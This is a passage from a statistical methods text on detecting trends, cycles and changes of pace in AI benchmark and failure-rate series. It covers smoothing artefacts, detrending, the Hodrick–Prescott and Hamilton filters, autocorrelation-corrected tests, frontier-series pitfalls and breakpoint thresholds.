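A 12-month average and a year-on-year change both remove a 12-month swing completely, so they suit data with yearly seasons. Training cycles have no fixed length. If a failure rate swings 5 points either side of 20% every 18 months, its 12-month average still swings 2.1 points either side of 20%, and its year-on-year change swings 8.7 points either side of zero.

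A moving average can even turn peaks into troughs, because its gain is negative for some short cycles. *Better Avoid Running Means* (University of Potsdam, 2017) demonstrates this with an 11-point average of a sine wave that repeats every 7 points. The averaged wave is upside down and about a fifth of its original height.

An average centred on each date needs six months of later data. A trailing average uses only the latest 12 monthly readings, so it lags by five and a half months. If a score rises by 14 points a year, the trailing average is 6.4 points too low. Both averages also spread a sudden level shift over 12 months, so it looks like a year of faster growth.

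Differencing turns a steady trend into a constant, but it takes time to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose capability grows by 0.6 units a year and then jumps by 0.3. The year-on-year change is 0.9 for twelve months and then returns to 0.6. If the growth rate instead doubles to 1.2, the year-on-year change is only 0.75 after three months and takes a full year to reach 1.2. For the first six months, the one-off jump looks like the larger acceleration. Differencing also makes independent noise 1.41 times as large.

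### Waves made from noise

In 1927 the economist Eugen Slutsky applied a moving average to numbers from a public lottery and got waves that resembled a business cycle, as Pollock (2014) recounts in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*. That year, Yule showed that an equation in which each value depends on the previous two, plus random noise, can produce cycles regular enough to look mechanical. Statisticians call the appearance of waves in smoothed noise the Slutsky–Yule effect.

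It arises because neighbouring averages share most of their data. Two successive 12-month averages have 11 of their 12 readings in common, so their correlation is 11/12, or 0.92, even if the readings are independent. For normally distributed values with a correlation of r between neighbours, the average time between upward crossings of the mean is

2π / arccos(r) readings.

Independent monthly readings rise above their mean once every 4 months on average. Smoothing them with a 12-month moving average lengthens that interval to 15 months, and applying the same average again lengthens it to 44 months.

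Suppose a model's failure rate stays at exactly 20% and a tester measures it each month on 500 new cases. A 12-month average reduces the sampling error from 1.8 to 0.5 points, but the remaining error forms slow waves, typically more than a year long. On a chart that runs from 19% to 21%, these waves could easily be mistaken for the effect of training cycles.

As Pollock points out, a moving average doesn't strictly create these waves. Pure noise already contains swings of every length, and the average only removes the fast ones. But this doesn't make the waves any more informative about training. It helps to plot the raw values behind the smoothed line and to apply the same smoothing to simulated noise for comparison.

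Combining several processing steps makes the problem harder to notice. Pollock cites the long economic cycles that Simon Kuznets reported in 1961, which Howrey later traced to Kuznets' processing of the data. An AI analyst could make a similar mistake by comparing the average score over the past 12 months with the average over the 12 months before. That comparison multiplies the size of swings that repeat about every 32 months by 1.45 and weakens or removes much shorter ones, though it seems a cautious way to measure growth.

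### Subtracting a straight line

Linear detrending fits a straight line to the series and subtracts it. The line absorbs much of a slow swing if the record covers only part of that swing, as in the sine-wave example. If the series drifts like a random walk, what remains after the subtraction looks like a cycle.

Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, calculated that the strongest swing in a detrended random walk, the false cycle, has a period of 0.83 times the length of the record. Two years of data would therefore suggest a 20-month cycle, and three years a 30-month cycle. Pollock explains that a random walk looks similar at every scale, so the length of the record is the only timescale. An analyst can check a cycle by re-estimating its period on a shorter part of the record. A false period shrinks with the record, while a real one should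 stay roughly the same.

Pollock accepts this result for random walks but objects to treating an economy as one. Economies run into limits on labour and capacity and rebound from them. Detrended economic data look less like a random walk once the data contain more than two or three major swings. AI scores also have limits, but few series are long enough to show that many swings.

Linear detrending can also make a real acceleration look like a cycle. Suppose a score rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more. A single line fitted to all four years lies 3 points below the data at both ends and 3 points above the data in the middle. The detrended series therefore falls by 6 points and then rises by 6, like a four-year cycle, even though the score rose throughout.

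### Benchmark correlations after detrending

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used linear detrending to study why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. One possible reason is that newer models are better at everything. To remove that effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to 19 models' scores against their release dates for each of five benchmarks. Krakauer then correlated the distances from the lines, which show how much better or worse each model scored than expected for its date.

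The release-date trend lines accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores. Krakauer reports that removing the trends lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten correlations remained positive. The share of variance a single common factor could explain fell from 90% to 77%. The release-date trend therefore accounts for some of the agreement between benchmarks, but among models released at similar times, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on the other four.

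The two correlations may not be directly comparable, because Krakauer also gives 0.82 as the mean for a different set of eight benchmarks. For five benchmarks with nearly equal weights, a common factor that explains 90% of the variance implies a mean correlation of about (5 × 0.90 − 1)/4 = 0.875. The same calculation for 77% gives 0.71, which matches the reported value. On a like-for-like basis, the mean correlation probably fell from about 0.875 to 0.71, somewhat more than reported.

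Some of the remaining correlation could still come from time. Scores on a fixed test follow an S-shaped curve, so subtracting a straight line leaves a curve in the residuals, and benchmarks that bend at the same dates will have correlated residuals. Nelson and Kang also found spurious correlations between pairs of detrended random walks. Differences in model size could contribute too, since a small model usually scores below a flagship from the same month on every test. Nineteen models are too few to separate these explanations.

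### Local regression

Local regression allows the trend to bend. For each date, it fits a line to the nearby points, gives the closest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at that date as the trend. The main choice is how wide a window of dates to use. A wide window flattens real changes in slope, and a narrow one follows the noise.

Uneven release dates make it harder to choose a smoothing window. A one-year window contains nine ECI records at the end of the series, which runs to June 2026, but only one while GPT-4 held the lead. Using the nearest nine records instead gives a window of about two years at the start of the series and one at the end. The fitted curve would be smoother in the early years and more changeable later, even if underlying progress were equally steady throughout.

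### The Hodrick–Prescott filter and its critics

Economists often separate growth from business cycles with the Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter. It chooses trend values g(t) that minimise

Σ [y(t) − g(t)]² + λ × Σ [(g(t) − g(t−1)) − (g(t−1) − g(t−2))]².

The first sum penalises deviations of the trend from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's growth rate. With λ = 0 the trend reproduces the data, and as λ grows the trend approaches a straight line.

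The Hodrick–Prescott filter's smoothing parameter, λ, is usually set to 1,600 for quarterly data. In *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, Hodrick (2020) explains that he and Edward Prescott considered a 5% deviation from trend moderately large, and likewise a change of one eighth of a percentage point in quarterly growth, which gives (5 ÷ 1/8)² = 1,600. AI scores need a different calculation. If 2 ECI points is a moderately large deviation and 0.5 points a moderately large change in quarterly growth, λ should be (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16. In quarterly data, the trend absorbs half of a ten-year swing when λ is 1,600, and half of a three-year swing when λ is 16.

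*Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2018) argues that the filter produces patterns with no basis in the data. Changes in a random walk are unpredictable, yet the "cycle" the filter extracts from one is highly predictable. With λ = 1,600, the strongest swings in that cycle last about 30 readings, or two and a half years in monthly data. In a 2017 article with the same title, Hamilton reports that estimating λ from economic series gives values near 1. Hodrick and Prescott never claimed otherwise, since they described the probability model behind their choice of λ as false and offered it only as a guide.

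Hamilton's alternative is to predict each value from four consecutive earlier values, the latest from two years before. The prediction is the trend and the prediction error is the cycle. For a random walk, the error is the two-year change.

The replies found similar faults in this method. Moura's (2022) comment on Hamilton's paper showed that the method also extracts a persistent cycle from a random walk, because two-year changes measured one quarter apart share seven of their eight quarterly steps. In stock prices, the correlation between neighbouring values of the cycle was 0.89 with Hamilton's method and 0.76 with the HP filter. Hamilton's trend also lags the data by two years. *Trend-cycle decomposition in the presence of large shocks* reports a mechanical spike in Hamilton's estimates exactly two years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

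Simulations with a known trend and cycle favour different methods in different conditions. Hodrick found that Hamilton's filter did better on simple series such as random walks, and the HP filter on more complex ones with a slowly changing growth rate. Franke, Kukacka and Sacht (2024), in *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*, tested both on a sine wave around a straight trend. The HP filter captured the timing well, with a correlation of 0.975, but only three fifths of the amplitude. Hamilton's filter captured about one fifth of the amplitude and placed the peaks a quarter of a cycle from the true ones. The test assumes a smooth trend with a separate cycle, as the HP filter does. *Filtering Persistent and Asymmetric Cycles* reports simulations in which neither method preserved the true cycle.

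Both methods also need evenly spaced data, so an analyst of AI benchmarks would first have to interpolate between releases, which has the same drawbacks as Epoch AI's daily series. Hamilton's method uses up a lot of data. A monthly version of the ECI record from March 2023 to June 2026 has 40 values. Predicting each value from four consecutive monthly values, the latest of them two years earlier, leaves 13 values of the cycle, and the regression that produces them has five coefficients.

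### Estimating trend and cycle together

A structural model, also called an unobserved components model, describes how the trend and the cycle each develop and estimates both at once. Hodrick fitted one that Clark proposed in 1987 to the logarithm of US output from 1947 to 2019. In outline, it has three equations:

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + growth(t−1) + random shock

growth(t) = growth(t−1) + small random shock

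cycle(t) = 1.510 × cycle(t−1) − 0.565 × cycle(t−2) + random shock.

The observed value is the trend plus the cycle. An algorithm called the Kalman filter updates its estimates of both with each new value, and a second pass revises the earlier estimates. With the coefficients above, a shock to the cycle builds for about three quarters and then fades, and the cycle has no period of its own.

This approach suits AI data better than the fixed filters do. It can handle irregular dates, give each score its own measurement error and include a jump where a test changed. It also gives an interval for the trend at every date, although the interval is reliable only to the extent that the equations describe the data well.

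The data may contain little information about the most important parameter, the size of the shocks to the growth rate, which determines whether progress can permanently speed up or slow down. Hodrick estimated the standard deviation of these shocks at 0.021 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.016, so even 289 quarters of data barely showed whether growth drifted at all. Hodrick then simulated 5,000 series of the same length from this model, in which growth does drift. In every one, a standard test wrongly indicated that growth kept returning to a fixed rate. For an AI series with a few dozen scores, the estimate of this parameter would depend almost entirely on the analyst's assumptions.

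Clark's model also assumes that shocks to the trend and to the cycle are unrelated. Hodrick cites research finding that US data generally contradict this. The assumption could fail for AI too, for example if a new training method permanently raised ability but disrupted refusals for one release.

### The latest dates

All of these methods are weakest at the end of a series, which is usually the part readers care about most. Estimates in the middle use data from both sides, but the estimate for the latest date can use only past data, so we can't tell from it whether a lasting change has started or a swing will soon reverse.

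Local regression is less precise at the end of a series than in the middle. With evenly spaced readings, equal weights and a window of fixed length, the window at the latest date contains half as many readings over half as much time as one in the middle. The standard errors of the level and the slope are then both √8 = 2.8 times as large. If the standard error of the slope is 2 points a year in the middle, it is 5.7 at the end, so a rise in the slope of 6 points a year would be three standard errors in the middle but only about one at the end.

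The HP filter with λ = 1,600 gives the last reading a weight of about 20% in the trend value for its own date, compared with about 6% for a reading in the middle of a long series. If the newest score is 3 points too high by chance, it raises the latest trend value by 0.6 points, and later readings pull that value back down.

These revisions can change whether a movement looks temporary or permanent. When Hamilton applied the HP filter to US stock prices using all the data, the trend ran smoothly through the booms and crashes of the 2000s, which made them look temporary. He then recalculated each trend value using only the prices available at the time, and the trend followed the booms and crashes as if they were permanent.

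An analyst of AI scores can run the same check by recalculating the trend at each past date, using only the models released by then. The usual size of the later revisions to those estimates shows how far to trust the newest one. The recalculation should also use the scores published at the time, because METR and others have since revised many of them.

### Finding a period in uneven data

The Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a method from astronomy, looks for cycles without requiring regular dates. For each trial period P, it fits

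y(t) = m + a × sin(2πt/P) + b × cos(2πt/P)

to the readings at their actual dates and records the share of variance that the curve explains. The period with the largest share is the best candidate. If the series has a trend, the analyst should add it to the equation, since removing it first can produce the false cycle that Nelson and Kang described.

Searching many periods makes it easy to find a good fit by chance. For n readings with independent, normally distributed noise and no cycle, the probability that a curve with one given period explains more than a share z of the variance is (1 − z)^((n−3)/2). If the search covers the equivalent of n/2 independent periods, a 5% false-alarm rate requires these shares:

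| Models | Share of variance the best curve must explain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 40 | 28% |

A swing whose amplitude equals the standard deviation of the noise has about an even chance of passing with 25 models. A swing with half that amplitude needs about 100 models for the same chance. These numbers are optimistic for AI scores, which may drift. Vaughan and colleagues' rough guide of five repetitions applies however many models the record contains.

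A Gaussian process describes how closely values at different dates should resemble each other, given the time between them. In a simple version, the correlation between two values Δ months apart is exp(−Δ/τ), so a larger τ makes it fade more slowly. This is the damped random walk that Vaughan and colleagues compared with a sine wave. Other formulas add a trend or a repeating pattern. Fitting a Gaussian process to a series gives a curve with an uncertainty band that widens in the gaps between releases and after the last one.

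The number of models matters less here than the length of the record. If τ is six months and the record covers three years, the relative standard error of the estimated variance of the swings is at least about √(2 × 6/36) = 58%, even if the average level is known and there is no measurement error. Reducing it to 20% would take a 25-year record, and more frequent releases would hardly shorten that.

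### Comparing models at the same stage

If a metric rises and falls with the stages of training, an analyst can use a simpler remedy and compare each model with its predecessor at the same stage, without estimating a period. This resembles a year-on-year comparison but follows the training cycle instead of the calendar, so it still works when one generation takes five months and the next takes nine.

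Suppose a developer publishes failure rates for two generations at three stages:

| Stage | Older generation | Newer generation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| After preference training | 12% | 9% | −3 points |
| After RL | 16% | 13% | −3 points |

Comparing the older model after preference training with the newer one after RL would suggest that the failure rate rose from 12% to 13%. But at each stage, the newer model's rate was 3 points lower than the older model's. If the newer model's rate had been lower at the first two stages but higher after RL, the analyst would know to look for a change in the RL stage.

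With several generations, a regression can give each stage its own level and all of them a common slope:

score = level of the stage + slope × date + noise.

Three stages in each of four generations give 12 values for estimating four parameters. These values carry less information than 12 independent ones, because stages within a generation share pretraining.

The method relies on each stage having roughly the same effect in every generation. If a developer doubles the amount of RL, part of the difference between generations after RL reflects the longer stage. Outsiders can seldom apply the full method because few developers publish intermediate checkpoints like those for OLMo 3. For closed models, they can still compare the first flagship release of each generation with that of the next, and keep later updates and cheaper product lines in separate series.

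## Testing whether a slope exceeds what persistence can produce

Comparing models at the same stage gives a cleaner series, but its slope may still not reflect a lasting trend. If each model inherits some of its predecessor's strengths and weaknesses, neighbouring scores tend to deviate in the same direction, and a few such deviations in a row can tilt a fitted line. A sound test compares the observed slope with the slopes that this persistence alone would produce.

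### Effective sample size

The ordinary test divides the slope by its standard error,

standard error = s / √Σ (t(i) − t̄)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores around the line. Suppose 20 evenly spaced scores rise by 6 points a year with a standard error of 2. The ratio, called the t-statistic, is 3.0, which gives a p-value of 0.008 if the deviations from the line are independent.

Now suppose neighbouring deviations have a correlation of ρ, which falls to ρ² for scores two steps apart, ρ³ for three, and so on. The scores then carry about as much information as

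n(effective) = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.6, the 20 scores count as 20 × 0.4/1.6 = 5. The standard error grows by a factor of √(20/5) = 2, from 2 to 4 points a year, and the t-statistic falls to 1.5. The p-value rises to 0.15, or to 0.23 if the analyst also bases the degrees of freedom on five scores instead of 20.

The doubling has two sources. With 20 scores and ρ = 0.6, fitted slopes vary 1.71 times as much as they would with independent deviations. The fitted line also absorbs some of the slow deviations, so the remaining scatter looks about 14% too small. The combined factor is 1.71/0.86, or about 2. In a series with no trend, the ordinary test would find a significant slope nearly 30% of the time instead of 5%.

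More frequent releases hardly help either. If developers released 40 models over the same period, neighbouring models would be half as far apart in time and ρ would rise from 0.6 to √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so the effective sample size would only increase from 5.0 to 5.1.

The formula needs a value for ρ, and short series tend to give one that is too low. Mudelsee, Scholz and colleagues (2009), in *Climate spectrum estimation in the presence of timescale errors*, give an approximation for the average estimate,

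average estimate of ρ = ρ − (1 + 3ρ) / (n − 1).

With 20 scores and a true ρ of 0.6, the estimate averages 0.45, which would give 7.5 effective scores instead of 5. An analyst can correct for this by solving the equation for ρ, though the approximation fails when ρ is close to 1. Fitting a slope as well as an average lowers the estimate further.

The estimate of ρ is also very uncertain. Its standard error is about √((1 − ρ²)/n) = 0.18 here, so values from 0.25 to 0.95 are plausible. The effective sample size could be anything from 12 to less than 1.

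### Persistence with uneven dates

For models released at irregular intervals, the analyst can use the correlation formula of the damped random walk:

ρ(Δt) = exp(−Δt/τ).

The persistence time τ is the gap over which the correlation falls to 37%. Suppose τ is six months. OpenAI's o3 took the ECI record 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so their deviations would have a correlation of 0.92. GPT-4 and the model that beat it 352 days later would have a correlation of 0.14.

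To estimate τ, the analyst first subtracts a fitted trend and then chooses the value that minimises

Σ [x(i) − exp(−(t(i) − t(i−1))/τ) × x(i−1)]²,

where x(i) is the deviation of model i. In words, this finds the rate of fading that best predicts each deviation from the one before it. Mudelsee published a version in 2002 that corrects the estimate's bias and gives a confidence interval. In the same year, Schulz and Mudelsee built the approach into REDFIT, a program that tests climate records for cycles. Because REDFIT works with the actual dates, it avoids the distortions that interpolation causes. According to the notes in dplR, a package for the statistical language R that includes the program, REDFIT splits a record into segments, removes a straight line from each, and averages their values of τ. A series of 20 AI scores is too short to split.

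A small historical dataset shows how uncertain τ can be. Franses (2021), in *Estimating persistence for irregularly spaced historical data*, studied the share of Holland's economy that depended on slavery, using figures for 24 of the years from 1738 to 1779. The correlation over one year was 0.536, which corresponds to a τ of 1.6 years. The article's results table gives a standard error of 0.152, so the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.7 to 5.5 years. Its conclusion gives 0.214 instead, which would extend the interval to 22 years, about half the length of the record. Because the correlation was below 1, Franses concluded that the share grew along a steady trend, but with the larger standard error the data can hardly exclude very long-lasting shocks.

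Given τ, the slope's variance is

σ² × Σ Σ w(i) × w(j) × exp(−|t(i) − t(j)|/τ),

where the sums run over all pairs of models, σ is the standard deviation of the deviations, and w(i) = (t(i) − t̄)/Σ(t(k) − t̄)² is the weight of model i in the slope. For the earlier example with releases in months 3, 7, 9, 20 and 21, a τ of six months would make the ordinary standard error about half as large as it should be.

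### Corrected tests with 10 to 30 scores

Generalised least squares (GLS) removes the correlation before fitting the line. For evenly spaced scores, GLS subtracts ρ times the previous score from each score, does the same with the dates, and fits a line to the results. For unevenly spaced scores, it uses a different ρ for each gap length and weights scores after long gaps differently from those after short ones.

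Two common versions differ only in how they treat the first score, which has no score before it. Cochrane–Orcutt drops it, while Prais–Winsten keeps it and multiplies it by √(1 − ρ²). *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* found that Cochrane–Orcutt performs poorly when persistence is strong and favoured Prais–Winsten. In a short series, dropping the first score can lose much of the information about the slope.

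Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, simulated series of 20 to 300 observations with 20 patterns of autocorrelation. The 95% intervals from Prais–Winsten generally had coverage closer to 95% than those from the alternatives. But no simulated correlation lasted more than three steps, so the results may not apply to drifts that last for many releases.

*A simulation study of trend detection methods for integrated ecosystem assessment* (Hardison, Perretti and colleagues, 2019) tested stronger persistence in simulated series of 10, 20 and 30 observations, using a statistical criterion to choose between ordinary regression and GLS. With ρ = 0.9 and no trend, this procedure found a significant slope in 26% of series with 30 observations and in about half of those with 10. Its false-positive rate came close to 5% only with more than 650 observations. The selection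 step probably contributed to the false positives, because a short series gives little evidence for the more complicated GLS model even when it is correct.

Newey–West errors keep the ordinary slope and enlarge only its standard error, using the observed correlations between residuals up to a chosen number of steps apart. The method needs no formula for how correlation fades, but it assumes the correlation is zero beyond that limit. A common rule sets the limit at n^(1/4) rounded down, which is 1 step for 10 scores and 2 for 20 or 30. In a long series with ρ = 0.6, stopping after two steps would enlarge the standard error by a factor of 1.43 instead of 2, even if the analyst knew the correlations exactly. The method also counts each model as one step from the last, regardless of how many months separate them.

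To estimate uncertainty with a block bootstrap, the analyst cuts the residuals into blocks of consecutive values, joins randomly chosen blocks into a new series, refits the line, and repeats this thousands of times. Mudelsee explains in *Persistence Models* that the resamples have to preserve the persistence of the original series. Blocks preserve only part of it, because the correlation breaks where two blocks meet. With ρ = 0.6, blocks of five scores increase the standard error by a factor of about 1.6, when the correct factor is 2. Longer blocks preserve more of the persistence, but a series of 20 scores contains only two separate blocks of ten.

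The choice of method can change whether a result is statistically significant, even in a much longer series. Bottomley and colleagues analysed 155 months of hospital admissions in Kenya around the introduction of a pneumonia vaccine. The estimated reduction in severe pneumonia was 26–28% with every method. The 95% interval ran from 11.5% to 39.8% with ordinary regression and from 6.4% to 43.1% with Newey–West, but from −2.2% to 47.0% with Prais–Winsten, which includes zero. They also cite an evaluation of published studies in which pairs of methods gave different results on significance in 4% to 25% of comparisons.

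GLS is also problematic when ρ may equal 1, because the best way to estimate the slope depends on whether it does. If ρ equals 1, the noise is a random walk (it has a unit root), and the best estimate is the average change per step, which depends only on the first and last scores. A line fitted through all the scores is best when the noise fades quickly.

Perron and Yabu (2009), in *Estimating deterministic trends with an integrated or stationary noise component*, proposed a test for an analyst who doesn't know which case applies. It estimates ρ from the detrended series, sets it to exactly 1 if the estimate is close enough to 1, and then applies GLS. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *The impact of the initial condition on robust tests*, describe a version in which close enough means within 1/√n of 1. With 20 scores, any estimate from 0.78 to 1.22 becomes 1, and with ten scores the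 range starts at 0.68. A short series with only moderate persistence can therefore be treated as a random walk.

Bunzel and Vogelsang's 2005 test shrinks the t-statistic by a factor that depends on how much the series resembles a random walk. This allows the same significance threshold for series with or without random-walk behaviour.

Harvey and colleagues showed that both tests are sensitive to a first observation far from the trend. In their large-sample calculations, Perron and Yabu's test could find a non-existent trend about 40% of the time instead of 5%. It could also miss almost every real upward trend if the series started far above it. Bunzel and Vogelsang's test didn't produce too many false positives, but it often missed real trends. This could matter for an AI series that starts with GPT-4, which may have been far ahead of its time. Harvey and colleagues recommend dropping some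 of the earliest observations, but a series with only 20 observations would lose a large share of its data.

### Rank tests and the frontier

The Theil–Sen slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of scores, so a few extreme scores barely affect it. Analysts often combine it with the Mann–Kendall test, which counts how many pairs rise and how many fall over time:

S = number of rising pairs − number of falling pairs.

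For independent scores without a trend or ties, S has mean zero and variance n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. With 20 scores, the standard deviation of S is 30.8, and a rise is significant at the 5% level if at least 126 of the 190 pairs rise.

The test assumes independent observations, but not a normal distribution or a straight trend. Hardison and colleagues also tried trend-free pre-whitening, a corrected version that removes the Theil–Sen slope, subtracts ρ times the previous value, adds the slope back and then counts the pairs. With 30 observations, ρ = 0.9 and no trend, their figures imply false-positive rates of roughly 59% for the ordinary test and 35% for the corrected one. The corrected test's rate was hardly any higher with ten observations than with 30, but it stayed above 5% even with 650.

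The Mann–Kendall test is meaningless on a frontier series because each record is higher than all earlier ones, so every pair rises however the underlying models perform. The 18 models that held the ECI record up to June 2026 form 153 rising pairs and no falling ones, which puts S 5.8 standard deviations above zero, but any list of 18 successive records would give the same result.

Five records are enough for significance at the 5% level. If 40 equally good models come out one after another, luck alone produces five or more records 42% of the time, and the test would give a significant upward trend in every such case. Correcting for autocorrelation doesn't help, because the order of the records carries no information. An analyst can instead apply the test to the scores of all comparable models, including those that set no record.

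### Simulating a series without a trend

Simulation can reproduce the actual release dates and the frontier rule, which none of these formulas can do. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a process without a trend, such as deviations that fade with a persistence time τ, a random walk, or a cycle with a random starting phase. This is the null model.
2. Generate a true value for every model at its real release date. For fading deviations with a standard deviation of 1, draw the first value x(1) from a normal distribution. Then multiply each value by exp(−Δt/τ) and add normal noise with variance 1 − exp(−2Δt/τ) to get the next.
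3. Scale the values to the size of the real deviations and add the measurement error of each score.
4. Apply every processing step used on the real data, such as keeping only records or interpolating between them, and fit the same line.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Count the simulated slopes at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to that count and to the number of simulations, and divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

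Mudelsee and colleagues use the recipe in step 2 to test climate records for cycles. The *ar1_model* function in the Python package Pyleoclim generates such values for any list of dates. The simulation has to include models that set no record. If the analyst simulated only the 18 dates on which the ECI record changed, they would apply the frontier rule to too few models, and the simulated frontiers would rise too little.

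The p-value depends heavily on the null model. For a complete, evenly spaced series, one can calculate it directly. In the earlier example, ten monthly readings of a failure rate gave a fitted fall of 11.5 points. The table shows how often different trendless processes produce a fitted rise or fall at least that large. The first four processes have random monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 3 points.

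| Null model | Probability of a fitted change of at least 11.5 points |
|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.01% |
| Fading deviations, ρ = 0.6 | 3% |
| Fading deviations, ρ = 0.9 | 16% |
| Random walk | 22% |
| 18-month cycle, amplitude 4 points | 0% |
| 18-month cycle, amplitude 6 points | 37% |

Ten readings are too few to tell whether ρ is 0.6 or 0.9, or whether the amplitude is 4 or 6 points, so the data alone don't determine which p-value is right. Estimating τ from the same series doesn't solve this, because the result depends on whether the analyst removes the fitted trend first. Removing it also removes some of the persistence and makes the slope look more significant. Leaving it in counts real progress as persistence and makes the slope look less significant.

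Reporting the persistence at which the conclusion changes is more informative. In the example, the fall stops being significant at the 5% level once ρ exceeds about 0.67. Readers can then judge whether stronger persistence is plausible, perhaps by looking at longer series of similar metrics.

Epoch AI puts the ECI's average rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which amounts to 28 points over two years. The frontier of a random walk without a trend would have a 5% chance of rising that far only if its quarterly steps had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Large falls between successive models would then be as common as large gains, and nothing in the ECI's recent history suggests that they are. Persistence therefore can't easily explain the ECI's rise, although it might still explain a change in the slope.

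### Error bars on single scores

The simulation needs a measurement error for each score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Related questions make the standard error larger. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages and 0.44 points without doing so. The test is as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, accounting for the repeated problems nearly doubled the standard error.

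Asking each question several times reduces the randomness from a model's answers but not from the choice of questions. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, even without randomness in the answers.

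Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In one constructed example, lowering it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. A tester who changed the temperature partway through a series could therefore create a level shift of 8 percentage points.

Some of the measurement error cancels when all models are scored on the same test. If the questions happen to be easy, every score is too high and the slope hardly changes. When the errors of any two models have correlation r, the part of the slope's standard error due to measurement is multiplied by √(1 − r), which reduces it to 71% of its original size if r is 0.5. Treating the published error bars as independent would then overstate the uncertainty of the slope. The errors no longer cancel in this way if the test changes partway through the series.

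Measurement error can also make persistence look weaker than it is. Suppose true deviations have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.6, and each score has an independent measurement error with the same standard deviation. The observed correlation is then 0.3. In a long series, an analyst who used that figure in the formula for the effective sample size would get a standard error about 14% too small. Structural models avoid this by estimating the persistent deviations and the measurement error separately.

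When another model grades the answers, these formulas give only a minimum for the true error, because they leave out the judge and prompt errors that Messing measured.

### Models from the same developer

Models from one developer often share data and training methods, and sometimes a base model, which is a pretrained network used to make several products. Their deviations can therefore be correlated even if the models are released far apart in time.

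Differences between developers can create a slope even when no developer improves. Suppose one developer releases a model every three months for two years, and each scores 60%. A second developer starts a year later on the same schedule, and its models each score 70%. A line fitted to all 12 scores rises by 3.7 percentage points a year. Giving each developer its own intercept in the regression reduces the slope to zero.

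However, that regression measures only progress within developers. If new companies really do push the field forward, it omits their contribution to the trend. To measure the whole field's progress, an analyst can leave the levels out of the regression and instead include random differences between developers in the null model.

Standard errors that allow for correlation within each developer are another option, but they work poorly with only four or five developers. In a simulation, the analyst can draw one random value per developer and one per base model, then add to each score the values for its developer and base model. The analyst must also assume the size of these shared effects, so trying several values is useful.

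### Slopes that are not significant

A slope that fails such a test may still be real. In the example with 20 scores, the corrected standard error was 4 points a year, so the 95% interval around the estimated slope of 6 runs from roughly −2 to 14. The data are compatible with no trend, but also with a slope more than twice the estimate.

Before running a test, an analyst can calculate which slopes it would probably detect. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 points a year in this example. A steady gain of 6 points a year would usually go undetected. In the simulations by Hardison and colleagues, no method detected a strong trend in more than half of the ten-observation series, even though the noise was independent.

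To claim there is no meaningful trend, the analyst has to decide in advance which slopes are too small to matter, then show that all the plausible values lie within that range. If a change in a failure rate of up to 2 points a year in either direction would be negligible, the usual version of this test requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −2 and 2. With a standard error of 4, the interval would be about 13 points wide, so no estimate could meet that condition.

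A longer record reduces the slope's standard error most when deviations from the trend fade. In that case, at a constant rate of releases, doubling the length of a long series divides the standard error by about 2.8, so here it would fall from 4 points a year to 1.4. If the noise is a random walk, doubling the length divides the standard error by only 1.4.

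## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

A significant upward trend does not show whether the rise has become faster. Testing for a change of pace takes more data than testing for a trend, because the analyst has to estimate one slope before the change, another after it, and usually the date of the change.

### Searching for a breakpoint

Piecewise regression fits a line that can bend at a breakpoint τ:

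y(t) = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ) + noise.

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + d after it. An analyst who knows τ in advance, for example from a developer's records, can divide the estimate of d by its standard error. If this ratio, T, is above about 2 or below about −2, the change in slope is significant at the 5% level.

More often, the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest |T|. The largest of many values tends to be high even if nothing has changed, so the usual threshold produces too many breaks. The economist Donald Andrews calculated suitable thresholds in 1993 and published more accurate ones ten years later. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives these 5% thresholds, which apply to T² when only one parameter can change:

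| Parameters that can change | Date fixed at the midpoint | Search over the middle 70% | Search over the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 5.97 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

Searching the middle 70% of the series for a break in one parameter raises the threshold for |T| from 1.95 to 2.95. An analyst who searched but kept the lower threshold would falsely detect a break in about 40% of long series that have none.

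These thresholds assume a long series and don't strictly cover regressions on time, so they are only a guide for AI scores. It is safer to use the real release dates to simulate series that have no break, repeat the whole search on each, record the largest |T| from each search, and use the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold.

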